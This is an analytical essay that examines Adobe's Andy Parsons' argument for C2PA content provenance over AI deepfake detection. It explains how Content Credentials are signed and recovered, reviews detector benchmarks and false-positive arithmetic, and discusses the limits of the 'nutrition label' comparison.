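# Andy Parsons' argument for content provenance over AI deepfake detection

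## Who is Andy Parsons, and what are the two approaches he compares?

Andy Parsons is an engineer and company founder who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, which makes Photoshop. Since 2020 he has argued that people who want to know whether a picture or recording is authentic should rely less on detection and more on provenance. Detection uses software to check the file itself for signs that AI made or altered it. Provenance is a verifiable record of where the file came from and how it changed.

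### Parsons, the CAI and C2PA

Before Adobe, Parsons founded Workframe, which made collaboration software for architecture teams. He also co-founded the digital health company Twill Health, was chief technology officer of McKinsey's educational technology group, and spent years as a professional jazz musician. He joined Adobe in early 2020 as head of engineering for the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe had announced in November 2019 with Twitter and The New York Times as founding partners. *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* (Parsons, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum on AI and elections, lists his title as Senior Director of the CAI. By April 2026 he was Global Head of Content Authenticity at Adobe, according to the speaker page of NAB Show, a broadcasting trade fair.

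People often confuse the CAI with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Parsons works for both. The CAI, which belongs to Adobe, campaigns for provenance, supplies open-source tools and has more than 6,000 members, including news organizations and camera makers. C2PA, a standards body under the Linux Foundation, writes the technical rules that everybody's tools are supposed to follow. Adobe co-founded it in 2021 to combine the CAI's work with Project Origin, a similar effort led by Microsoft and the BBC. Parsons holds Adobe's seat on C2PA's steering committee and co-chairs the task force on conformance, the program that checks whether products follow the standard.

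The CAI and C2PA divided their roles only after the CAI was founded. In *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, Parsons (2020) still gave the CAI's mission as developing "the industry standard for verifiable content attribution". In *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, Parsons and Rosenthol (2024) presented C2PA as the standards organization and the CAI as the 2019 gathering where the conversation began. The two are still confused in public. In a fifth-anniversary post, C2PA (2026) counted "more than 6,000 members and affiliates" with live applications of the standard. That figure looks much more like the CAI's membership than C2PA's own, which C2PA had reported the previous September as about 300 organizations, institutions and individuals.

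Parsons has a stake in this comparison because his employer, Adobe, would benefit if provenance became the normal way to establish trust in media. Adobe sells editing software and AI image tools, runs the CAI and helped write the standard. This doesn't show that his claims are false, but it is a reason to check them against other people's evidence.

### Two harms from the same technology

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered so that it appears to show something that did not happen. The obvious harm is that people believe it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), cites research in which people performed near chance at telling generated faces from real ones and sometimes rated the generated faces as more trustworthy.

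The other harm is the "liar's dividend". Once everybody knows that software can fabricate a video, a politician embarrassed by a real one can call it fake, and some of the audience will believe it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with its American, British and Canadian counterparts, describes this as deliberate abuse of a general loss of trust in media. It says that the more questionable material there is, the easier it becomes to discredit legitimate material.

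These harms call for somewhat different remedies. A record made at the moment of capture provides evidence that footage is real, so it is better suited to defending real footage than to exposing a fake, which takes evidence against the file. It can still help a little with exposing fakes. The agencies point out that if an official always signs genuine recordings, an unsigned fake of that official becomes harder to pass off.

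Parsons argues for relying mainly on provenance, while keeping a role for detection. In *Welcome Andy Parsons*, the post that announced his arrival at Adobe, he wrote that advances in synthetic media were turning detection into "an escalating arms race", but he also named it as one of three pillars of online trust, with education and attribution. The 2024 slides still include detection, alongside provenance, education and policy.

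### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most current detectors are trained models. Developers collect many images or videos, label each one authentic or fake, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Jia and colleagues describe early detectors that relied on odd patterns in an image's frequencies and on traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a coarse image into a fine one. Other detectors reconstruct the image with a generative model and measure how closely the copy matches, which tends to differ between generated images and camera images. Newer ones combine such local traces with broad visual features that a larger model learned elsewhere. The great advantage of all these detectors is that they need only the file, so they work even when the people who made the media haven't cooperated.

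The detector outputs a score, such as 0.7 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake. Turning that score into a verdict requires someone to choose a threshold. A file that scores 0.7 counts as fake if the threshold is 0.5, but as authentic if it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also produces more false positives, which are authentic files wrongly flagged as fake. No threshold eliminates both false positives and missed fakes unless the scores of fake and authentic files do not overlap. How much an error matters depends on the use, and Jia and colleagues note that a score good enough to decide which files a human should look at first may be far too weak to support a public accusation.

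### One photograph, from camera to reader

Provenance, by contrast, starts when a file is made. C2PA has defined a provenance record called the Content Credential, or "manifest" in the technical documents. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, removes a parked van from it with an AI tool, and sends it to a newspaper. The steps below follow version 2.3 of the specification, dated January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

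When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They include details of the camera, perhaps the GPS position, a thumbnail of the image, and the action "created". Every ordinary manifest must also include an assertion that ties the record to this exact file. For that, the camera computes a hash, a short string of fixed length calculated from the file's bytes. If a single byte changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. C2PA calls this link between the record and the file a hard binding.

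The camera then assembles the claim, a list that refers to each assertion together with that assertion's own hash. Finally it signs the claim with a private key and embeds the whole bundle in the JPEG. The layering is what makes one signature enough:

- The signature covers the claim.
- The hashes in the claim cover the assertions.
- The hash in the binding assertion covers the picture.

Repainting the sky breaks the bottom layer, and rewriting the GPS assertion breaks the middle one. Replacing a hash to hide either change breaks the signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce again.

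Removing the van changes the picture's bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, records the result, and keeps that manifest, with its original hash, inside the new file as an "ingredient", C2PA's word for an earlier asset used to make the present one. It then writes a second manifest with a list of its actions, a hash of the edited picture and a new signature. This manifest can record that an AI tool made the change and can include the prompt. The photographer may not have to switch any of this on. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* describes a rollout during August 2026, after which Adobe's applications attach C2PA records automatically when people create or edit content with AI.

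If the newspaper only adds a record that it published the picture, it can attach a lighter "update manifest", which needs no new hash because the image is the same. If its website shrinks the image to fit a phone screen, the bytes change again, and the newspaper's software has to write another full manifest.

A reader who opens the credential sets off a check by a program called a validator, which sorts manifests into three grades:

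1. A Well-Formed manifest follows the rules of the format.
2. A Valid manifest is also unchanged since somebody signed it, and the signer's certificate was in date and nobody had revoked it.
3. A Trusted manifest is Valid, and its certificate also traces back to an issuer on a list that the validator accepts.

The certificates are the same kind of digital identity document that secures websites, and C2PA keeps an official list of approved issuers. The Trusted grade matters because a forger can set up a private issuer and use it to sign a Valid manifest, but should not be able to get a Trusted one. Separately, the validator recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record.

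### What the signature proves

If all these checks succeed, the reader knows that the record and the protected parts of the file haven't changed since signing, and that the signing key belongs to a signer on the list, but not that the statements in the record are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a manifest crediting a human author can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated every pixel. Even a true record doesn't establish that the scene was what it seemed. A camera pointed at a staged event, or at a good print of a generated image, will sign the result like any other photograph.

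C2PA is open about the limits of its system. Under its specification, the system checks only whether assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. In an explainer on common questions, C2PA (2025) says it does not judge whether provenance data is "true". However, its use of the word "authenticity" causes confusion. The specification's glossary defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, which is much narrower than what most people mean by the word. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical security study, uses the ordinary sense when it objects that C2PA "was not designed to determine authenticity" and that promotional material and some advocates have suggested otherwise.

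In our example the signers are a camera and a piece of software, not a photographer. C2PA had taken personal and organizational identity out of its core specification and left it to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. Parsons and Rosenthol summed up the standard's focus as "The How not the Who." The signer is responsible only for what the specification calls "created" assertions, not for "gathered" ones that came from elsewhere, such as text that a person typed in. The hash may also cover a GPS position in the photo's ordinary metadata, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, even if the signer never asserted it.

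So the reader has to decide how far to trust the signer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, makes the same point. Parsons says in his slides that trust "isn't binary" and that a human determines it, not a machine. His comparison of a Content Credential to a food label assumes that the reader makes this judgment.

### Getting back a lost record

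The hash is strict by design, so it no longer matches once a platform recompresses an uploaded photo, even if a viewer would notice no difference. Many platforms also drop the attached manifest, and a screenshot doesn't include it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent", and ordinary sharing often removes it.

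C2PA's answer is the "durable" Content Credential. Whoever makes the record stores a copy in an online repository and adds a second way to find it, based on how the picture looks rather than its exact bytes. C2PA calls this link a soft binding, and there are two kinds.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound. An encoder makes changes too small for people to notice, which together encode an identifier. A decoder can later read the identifier, even from a resized or recompressed copy, and look up the matching record. The decoder can run on the reader's own device and send only the identifier to the repository, so the reader doesn't have to upload the picture. The cyber agencies mention experiments in which researchers recovered credentials even from printed copies.

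Fingerprinting doesn't change the file. Software computes a compact description of the picture, stores it with the record, and later searches for the closest match to a given copy. This is useful when a file has neither manifest nor watermark. But two similar photographs of the same flooded street could produce similar fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found this way. Young and colleagues are stricter and would keep fingerprints for manual forensic work. They regard a secure manifest recovered through a watermark as a promising route to high-confidence results.

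Neither method fully restores the original guarantee. The recovered record contains the hash of the file its maker signed, and the recompressed copy on the reader's screen will not match it. The record gives the history of a picture that the copy appears to derive from, but not of anything done to the copy since then. The reader can compare the copy with the thumbnail in the record and may see that something has changed. Recovery also depends on somebody having stored the record and keeping the repository running. C2PA does not prescribe a central repository, and in September 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right one when no list names it.

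## Why does Parsons say detection cannot win, and is he right?

Parsons had already written that detection was turning into an arms race in *Welcome Andy Parsons*, the post that announced his arrival at Adobe, but his view of how much detection could still contribute changed. In August 2020, in *CAI Achieves Milestone*, he called the effort to spot deepfakes with AI "important" and asked whether there shouldn't also be a transparent way to show who made a picture and how it had changed. In October he told a photo-metadata conference that detection "leads to an arms race". He added on his slide that the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest for detectors, had reached 65% accuracy, which "falls well short of needs".

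His strongest statements date from 2023. In April he told Tech Brew that pictures and audio were about to become so realistic that detection would be "effectively impossible, certainly in terms of social media scale". In November Parsons (2023) wrote in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that "detection is not the answer". He gave two reasons there, both separate from the arms race: detectors make too many errors for the public to rely on them, and their verdicts often come after millions of people have seen the fake.

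He has said less about this since then. The 2024 slides again listed detection among the remedies. CES's *Andy Parsons*, an undated speaker page from the consumer electronics show, lists him on a panel about fighting deepfakes "with detection and authentication via AI", though the organizers chose that wording. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, he argued that advertisers need provenance as a trust signal. His remarks quoted in *As synthetic media goes viral, advertisers push for tamper-proof trust signals* (Kumar, 2026) don't mention detection. This is too little to show that he changed his mind, and the Senate statement remains his fullest case.

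Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, made a similar argument. *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes* (Vanian, 2020) reports that in October 2020 Rao described an arms race in which bad actors keep producing fakes that elude the best software, making it hard to build detection tools that work. In an interview with Barrett (2023), published in *How Adobe plans to help you spot a deepfake*, Rao used the harsher phrase "frankly, insoluble" about stopping bad actors from spreading misinformation with AI tools, which is a wider problem than detection.

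### Do detectors fall behind?

"Arms race" covers two different problems. New generators leave different traces from old ones, so a detector can become outdated even if nobody is trying to beat it. A forger may also alter a fake on purpose until it gets past the detector. The evidence Parsons cited in 2020 was about the first problem.

Meta, then called Facebook, ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge from September 2019 to June 2020 with Microsoft, several universities and others. Jacobsen's *Deepfakes and the promise of algorithmic detectability* (2024) reports that the organizers paid more than 3,500 actors to appear in footage, swapped faces in it, and gave participants 115,000 videos to train on. The 2,114 participants submitted over 35,000 models. The organizers then tested the models on a second set of videos, hidden from participants, that included unfamiliar kinds of deepfake. *The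 DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) defends this design as giving a much more accurate picture of the state of the art. The winning model scored 82.56% on the public set and 65.18% on the hidden one.

Parsons calls the 65% an accuracy rate on his slide, but Meta reported it as average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above authentic files across all thresholds. The mistake doesn't change the conclusion that the detectors did poorly, because none of the top models got above 70% accuracy on the hidden set, and Meta called detection "still very much an unsolved problem".

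The same gap remained five years later. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Much of it came from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used by journalists and fact-checkers. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random authentic file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Open-source detectors that had come close to 1 on their original test sets scored 50% lower on this collection for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images, and none exceeded 0.58. Commercial products and open-source models retrained on part of the collection did better, but still fell short of human forensic analysts. People tend to upload what they can't judge for themselves, so this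 collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed.

The most recent test is more informative about why detectors fail. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 253,200 images, half of them photographs and half the output of 26 generators from 2025 and 2026. They first ran 15 detectors as their developers had released them. Most scored around 50%, which is chance on a balanced set, and three missed at least 99.8% of the fakes. They then retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the images. Their own new model reached 88.5%, and a design from 2020 went from 52.8% to 84.8%. So the old design still worked, but its original training examples were out of date.

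A retrained detector still makes many errors on images from generators that were not in its training set. Ding and colleagues tested their retrained model on nine such generators, and its accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 81.6%. On two complete outside datasets, its accuracy was 69.8% and 68.3%, and no other detector in the comparison was more accurate on either. The model often still ranked fakes above photographs fairly well, which suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from a poorly placed threshold for calling an image fake. A developer could adjust the threshold, but only after collecting examples from the new generator.

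Detectors perform worse against deliberate evasion. *WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six current detectors against publicly available image processing tools. The most effective tool against each one had a success rate between 25.25% and 100%, depending on the detector, even though nobody had tuned the tools against those detectors.

Defenders adapt too. *Fleet* (2026) proposes updating a detector from just a few examples of a new generator, which would shorten the period when it is out of date. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a contest that rewarded robust detectors. The organizers kept most of the best generators out of the training data and damaged half the test images with blur, compression and other distortions. Some of the entries needed a lot of computing power. One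 combined two models with 14 billion parameters in total and processed 2.21 images a second on a high-end chip, so a million images would take that chip more than five days. A large platform could afford many such chips, but a small newsroom would need a lighter model.

The arms race is real, but it doesn't show that detection must lose. It does mean that a detector needs constant updates, much like antivirus software, and that its published accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will catch next year's fakes.

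### Zhang's counter-argument

Some people at Parsons' own company think detection has the advantage. Richard Zhang, a principal scientist at Adobe Research, argues that a manipulated image must be flawless to escape detection, because a detector needs to find only one error, such as inconsistent geometry, jumbled text or a sampling mismatch too small for anyone to see (Adobe Research, 2026).

In one project, Zhang's team warped faces in Photoshop and trained a model to recognize the changes. People judged the faces correctly 53% of the time, while the model was right up to 99% of the time. Zhang and collaborators at UC Berkeley have also built a detector that can recognize images from generators it was not trained on. Adobe has used their research to monitor uploads to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace, where contributors must identify AI-generated work.

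This is a good reply to "effectively impossible". Software can still detect an image that looks real to people, and more than three years after Parsons' prediction, the retrained models in Ding and colleagues' test found usable traces in the newest images. The 99% figure is weaker evidence about the arms race than it sounds, because the team knew which tool had made the fakes and could produce as many training examples as it liked.

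The asymmetry also favors the forger, who can generate a hundred versions and publish the one that passes, so the detector has to catch them all. Real photographs also contain oddities, caused by compression, lenses and the processing inside phones. A detector that treated any single oddity as proof would label many honest photographers' work as fake. Zhang's argument covers catching fake pictures but leaves out the harm of mislabeling authentic ones.

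### How often is a flag right?

When fakes are rare, most of the images a detector flags can be authentic, even if its error rates are low. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic images. The detector will flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 authentic images, so only about 16% of its flags will be right.

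The reason is that authentic images outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces a large pile of false positives. In general, if a share *p* of the images is fake, and the detector catches a share *c* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *w* of the authentic images, then

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

For 90% of its flags to be correct in this example, a detector that catches 95% of fakes could wrongly flag no more than about one in 940 authentic images.

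These figures are illustrative, and real detectors do worse on real fakes. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, most of which had circulated with claims about news and public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The ten conventional detectors, which look only for visual traces, caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Eight general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots that accept images, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%. The best of the 24, Gemini 3.8 Flash with its reasoning set to low, caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

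The table applies those rates to a million images. Its last two rows assume that half the images are fake, based on an estimate by Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert who co-wrote the CAI's 2020 white paper. He estimates that about half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026).

| Detector | Share of images that are fake | Fakes flagged | Authentic images flagged | Flags that are right |
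|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Average conventional detector | 1% | about 2,800 | about 115,000 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 6,000 | about 15,500 | 28% |
| Illustrative (95% caught, 5% wrongly flagged) | 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 300,000 | about 7,900 | 97% |

If Farid's estimate is roughly right, false positives are no longer the main problem, because nearly every flag would be correct. But Gemini would miss 200,000 fakes, and readers used to seeing labels might assume an unlabelled picture had been cleared. Some of those fakes would be hard to catch even with a second detector, because at least three quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 37% of the fakes in Yu and colleagues' collection.

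This is the strongest of Parsons' three reasons, provided we keep his qualification that the errors are too high for *the public*. Someone scrolling through a feed sees only a label, not the score or threshold behind it, and doesn't know how common fakes are in that feed. Labeling a real war photograph as fake would also help anyone who wanted to dismiss it.

### Does the verdict come too late?

Parsons told the senators that "you can't retract lies at scale", and others share his concern about spread. Kumar reported that Deepak Goyal, of India's electronics and IT ministry, said at the India summit that the danger lies more in the amplification of synthetic media than in its creation.

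But detection doesn't have to be slow. Even the heavyweight contest entry took less than half a second per image, so a platform could check a file before anyone else sees it. Adobe Stock already does something like this when it monitors uploads. Results come late when nobody runs the check until a post has gone viral, or when a person has to confirm them.

But a platform usually does need a person to confirm a detector's flag. In the illustrative example, automatic blocking would take down 49,500 authentic images in every million images. Human review of all 59,000 flags would take time, and meanwhile the fakes would either spread or wait in a queue with the real images. So the timing objection is mostly about error rates, because platforms could act on flags at once if detectors made very few mistakes. Adobe Stock can tolerate more mistakes than a social network can, since a wrong flag there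 need only lead to a question for the contributor.

Small edits are harder to detect. Yu and colleagues note that proof of an edit may surface days after publication, when a reporter finds the original photograph or the creator explains the change. Parsons is right about the delay in these cases, and a faster tool wouldn't help if it can't detect the edit.

### Newsrooms, courts and investigators

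Most of this argument concerns screening millions of strangers' posts. An editor deciding whether to run one video faces a different problem. Somebody has usually already found the file suspicious, so the chance that it is fake may be far above 1%, which would make a detector's flag more likely to be correct. The editor can also delay publication, ask the source for the original file, and call people who were there. In court, careful examination of a recording can still be useful even if millions of people have already seen it.

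For example, Chandra and colleagues describe how the labellers of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* traced files to their original sources with reverse image searches, read fact-checkers' reports, and looked for signs such as lips out of step with speech. They never relied on audio detectors alone. If the sources couldn't settle whether a voice was synthetic, they marked it as fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed. When a second labeller checked a sample, the two disagreed on fewer than 10% of files. Most of those disagreements involved the label "unknown", and very few were about real versus fake. The option to answer "unknown" matters a great deal, and a detector that must answer "real" or "fake" doesn't have it.

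Context also helps software. In Yu and colleagues' study, the share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by about 13 percentage points when the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, which had included clues such as captions and visible watermarks. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every conventional detector missed. Using several kinds of detector can therefore turn up leads, but each one adds false alarms, and someone still has to check the results.

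A clean result from a detector is still not good evidence that a picture is authentic. Yu and colleagues compared 20 AI edits with the original photographs, and in 17 of the pairs most detectors accepted both versions. One pair closely resembles the flooded-street example. According to a Chinese news outlet, somebody removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit, so none would have helped an inspector.

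Human experts are no longer a safe fallback either. Farid now doubts his own abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), which is a reason to weigh forensic opinion more carefully and look for corroboration outside the file.

Even so, these users can't simply replace detection with provenance. TechRadar's *In an era of deepfakes, can digital evidence still be trusted?*, an opinion piece from August 2026, argues that establishing authenticity is becoming as important to investigators as analysing the evidence. Many of the files they have to authenticate will carry no Content Credential, and the camera's signature at capture can't be added later. For those files, investigators can either combine imperfect detection with other evidence or rely on the other evidence alone.

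"Detection is not the answer" is therefore a fair conclusion about public labels on a huge feed, at least at the error rates researchers measured in 2026. It doesn't follow for newsrooms, courts and investigators, who can treat a detector's score as a lead and reject it when other evidence contradicts it. Parsons' milder position, that detection is one remedy among several, fits the evidence better than what he told the Senate.

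## What does the "nutrition label" tell a viewer, and what does it leave open?

Even a good detector gives only a score, and the viewer still has to decide what to believe. Parsons wants the viewer to have a record of the file's history, called a Content Credential, which he usually compares to the nutrition label on packaged food.

### The label and the buyer

A nutrition label lists what is in the package, and the shopper decides whether to buy it. "You can buy the sugary food if you want it", Parsons told Tech Brew in April 2023. He says viewers of digital content should likewise be able to "make up their own minds" (quoted in Telecomlive, *To insulate reality from Gen AI, Adobe’s content authenticity web app*). On this view, an AI-generated picture is not bad in itself, and a credential that discloses the use of AI is information, not a warning. Watson (2024), in *Adobe's Andy Parsons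 discusses efforts to combat disinformation*, reports that Adobe does not want to put a "scarlet letter" on every piece of AI-generated content.

Parsons also uses the comparison to argue for brevity. In October 2023, when Adobe launched a "CR" icon to mark files with credentials, he said that a label "five miles long is not helpful to anyone", according to Digiday's *Adobe debuts new icon as a ‘nutrition label’ for generative AI content*. An hour of editing can produce a very long record, so Adobe divides it into layers. Parsons told the Senate that clicking the icon opens a short panel with the most important facts, such as the creator and whether generative AI was used. Anyone who wants more can take the file to a separate website, Verify, and compare it with the original. The drawback is that Adobe has to decide what goes on the short panel, and many viewers will never look further.

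Parsons told Tech Brew that it would be "great" if legislation made such labels compulsory, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with food labels, and that the CAI would be ready.

Parsons doesn't expect the label to stop people from spreading lies. In *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024), an interview with the camera review site DPReview, he said it was "not a silver bullet", because people share what fits their worldview, sometimes knowing it is fake. He wants, more modestly, for someone who receives a misleading image to be able to tap the label and find out what the image is, which he calls "a basic right".

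### Origin without a verdict

In a March 2023 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Parsons showed a photograph of Evan Low, then a member of California's state assembly, with an early version of the label's icon. He said the icon shows that there is more information to look at, but doesn't answer "is this true or false", or even whether the picture really shows Low. The transcript is CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*.

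In the same talk, Parsons described photographs that Ron Haviv took during the Bosnian war, which Rolling Stone had used in an investigation of war crimes. Haviv had smuggled one out of Bosnia in the 1990s, and the plan was to scan it on a device that supported C2PA. Parsons said this would give cryptographic proof of what the image is and who is responsible for it, but "not necessarily what's depicted". He could have added that a signature made at the scanner, decades after the event, can't establish when Haviv took the picture or how it left the country. A court would need Haviv's testimony and the magazine's reporting for that.

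In Parsons' best-known example, from the Senate statement, a candidate uses AI to remove distracting objects from the background of a genuine photograph of herself shaking hands with voters. Parsons argues that the picture is "still authentic for the purposes for which it is being shown", because she did shake hands with voters. A tag that reads only "AI" wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust the picture, while a credential would show who signed it and what changed.

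This is a persuasive argument against the bare tag but a weaker one for the credential, because Parsons tells us in advance that the people are voters and the removed objects were clutter. A viewer wouldn't know either. If the record includes a thumbnail of the original, the viewer can at least see what the candidate removed, which helps if the "clutter" was a row of protesters. But no signature can show that the people shaking her hand are voters and not campaign staff.

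A case similar to the candidate example arose in November 2026, when The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. It warned them by email that the program uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and that the resulting metadata can identify photographs as AI-generated, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Adobe says that users can't turn off these automatic labels. The Times has said that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, so it would probably reject the candidate's edited picture anyway, but here it objected partly to the label itself. Although the Times was a founding partner of the CAI, it seems to expect that an AI label would damage a news photograph. This supports Parsons' complaint about bare tags and suggests that people don't treat "made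 with AI" as a neutral ingredient.

The opposite case is an authentic picture with a false caption. Suppose somebody posts the earlier photograph of the flooded street a year later, with the van still in it and its credential valid, and claims that it shows this morning's flood in another town. Every check succeeds, because the caption is in the post and the signature covers only the file. If the record includes the date and GPS position, a viewer who opens it can catch the lie, but the photographer may have left those out. Even a complete record doesn't help if the caption gives the right date and place but falsely claims that the council had blocked the drains.

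This sort of deception is common. In an interview with Cooper for the British computing society BCS, John Collomosse, a senior scientist at Adobe, cited the human rights organization WITNESS as saying that most visual misinformation involves no AI, and often no editing. People take an unaltered picture and attach a false story to it. Collomosse sees this as a reason to adopt provenance, and he is right about old pictures passed off as new. But it is equally a reason not to expect too much of provenance, since the record covers only the file's history.

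### Who checks what is on the label?

Digiday notes that a 1990 law made food labels compulsory in the United States and required companies to make consistent and accurate claims in a standard format. Food companies write their own labels too, but an inspector can measure the sugar in a jar.

A Content Credential has to meet far fewer requirements than a food label. Parsons told the senators that credentials are "opt-in" and that creators choose what to disclose. He had a good reason, since a photographer who fears reprisals may need to stay anonymous, but a food company can't choose to leave sugar off its label. C2PA requires only two assertions in every manifest: the actions that the signer says were performed on the file, and the binding that ties the manifest to the file. The name, date and place are optional, and C2PA doesn't check whether the information a signer includes is true.

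C2PA's conformance program is the closest thing to a food inspector. Companies that want to join sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products follow the standard and meet its security requirements. C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass, and the signer's certificate records a security level. This gives people a reason to trust the product that writes the label, but no one checks the content that the label describes. For a photograph, the closest equivalent to testing the food is examining the file itself for signs of AI, which is detection. The food comparison therefore supports using both provenance and detection.

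The gap is widest for credentials that people issue to themselves. Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which opened to the public in April 2025, accepts any JPEG or PNG. The user can add a name and social media accounts, logging in to each account to prove ownership, and then promises that they own the image or have permission to sign it. The app returns a copy of the image with a signed credential. *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* pointed out that there was no way to verify the user's promise. The credential is good evidence that the holder of those accounts claimed the picture, which may be all an illustrator who wants credit needs. But it gives no information about how the picture was made, the equivalent of the ingredients on a food label.

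In *Adobe's Content Authenticity enters public beta, but with some flaws*, DPReview argued that Adobe was hiding this difference. It compared how Adobe's inspection tool displayed an image signed by its uploader and one signed by a camera at the moment of capture. An attentive reader could tell the two displays apart side by side, but someone who saw only the uploader's version would find nothing to indicate that information about how the image was made was missing. Adobe's wording was "information shared by people involved in making this content", which could describe a painter's month of work or an AI image from a generator that adds no credentials. DPReview wanted the stronger kind of record to be obvious at a glance, perhaps through color coding. It didn't object to self-signing itself, since a photographer can use the app to add a name to a camera's record.

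This fault is in the display, not the cryptography, and other developers can build better viewers. But most people will only see the display. A short label can also leave out important information. The most useful line on a self-signed credential would be "nobody has checked how this image was made", but a designer who wants to save space or please the person signing has an incentive to omit it.

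Parsons accepts that some pictures need stronger evidence than others. He told DPReview that footage from a police body camera might face scrutiny in court, but "I don't think anybody cares how secure a picture of my cat is". That seems right, but having different levels of security works only if viewers can tell which level a picture has.

The list of edits can also be incomplete. In October 2024 *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* reported that if a photographer edited a picture in Adobe's Lightroom, opened it in Photoshop, also an Adobe program, and saved it with a credential, the record left out everything done in Lightroom. C2PA acknowledges that provenance "is not always complete" and says that people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. That may be enough if the signer is a newspaper with a reputation to protect, but not if it is a stranger. In either case, the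 file may have edits that aren't listed.

### "Prove what's true"

Parsons sometimes claims more for the label than it can deliver. In his Senate statement, he says that technology companies and governments "will not be the arbiters of truth", but he also twice describes the aim as helping to "prove what's true" and asks for a way to "distinguish fact from fiction". He tells the senators that with the Verify website "you can always go back to the source to see what really happened".

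A charitable reading is that a record made at capture can help a photographer defend a genuine picture against the charge that it is fake, without judging anyone else's pictures. This is probably the best use of the system. But "what really happened" goes too far, because the Verify website can only show what happened to a file, and only if the record is complete. A senator could easily have taken the phrase to mean what happened in the world.

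Other advocates make the same mistake. Emily Harding, who opened the CSIS event, introduced the technology as a source of confidence that an image is "a true representation of what happened", shortly before Parsons told the same audience that the icon doesn't settle whether an image is true. Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who chaired C2PA, said that one application was "built to determine accuracy of current images". He had explained it much better earlier in the event, when he said that people choose whom to trust and C2PA can confirm that a piece of media came from the source they chose.

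### From attribution to deepfakes and back to creators

In its first years, the CAI talked mostly about attribution. Parsons used the word in the mission statement he gave in 2020, and *Adobe is adding its ‘content authenticity’ tool to the latest Photoshop beta* (Robertson, 2020) described the first public version as a way to build "trustworthy attribution" into a picture. From the beginning, the tool was meant to both credit artists and fight misinformation.

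By 2023 the second purpose had become the main one. Parsons told the CSIS audience that provenance was about "enabling good actors to behave responsibly", and he has used the phrase "good actors" since. The phrase is useful because it implies that people who want to deceive won't label their content. When the icon launched that October, he predicted that people would "habitually check for Content Credentials just like they look for nutrition labels", according to Marketing Brew's *Adobe debuts ‘nutrition label’ icon for AI-generated imagery*.

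The coverage of that launch shows how easily people could misunderstand the icon. Marketing Brew said the icon "denotes AI-generated content", and Digiday's headline also tied it to generative AI. But Nikon and Leica were planning to put the same credentials on photographs from their cameras to show that those pictures were real. Anyone who learned from the press that "CR" meant AI would have mistaken a real Leica photograph for an AI-generated image.

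The sharpest contrast with detection is in slides that the Content Authenticity Initiative presented in February 2024: "Proving what is real (as opposed to detecting what is false)". But even these slides list detection among the remedies.

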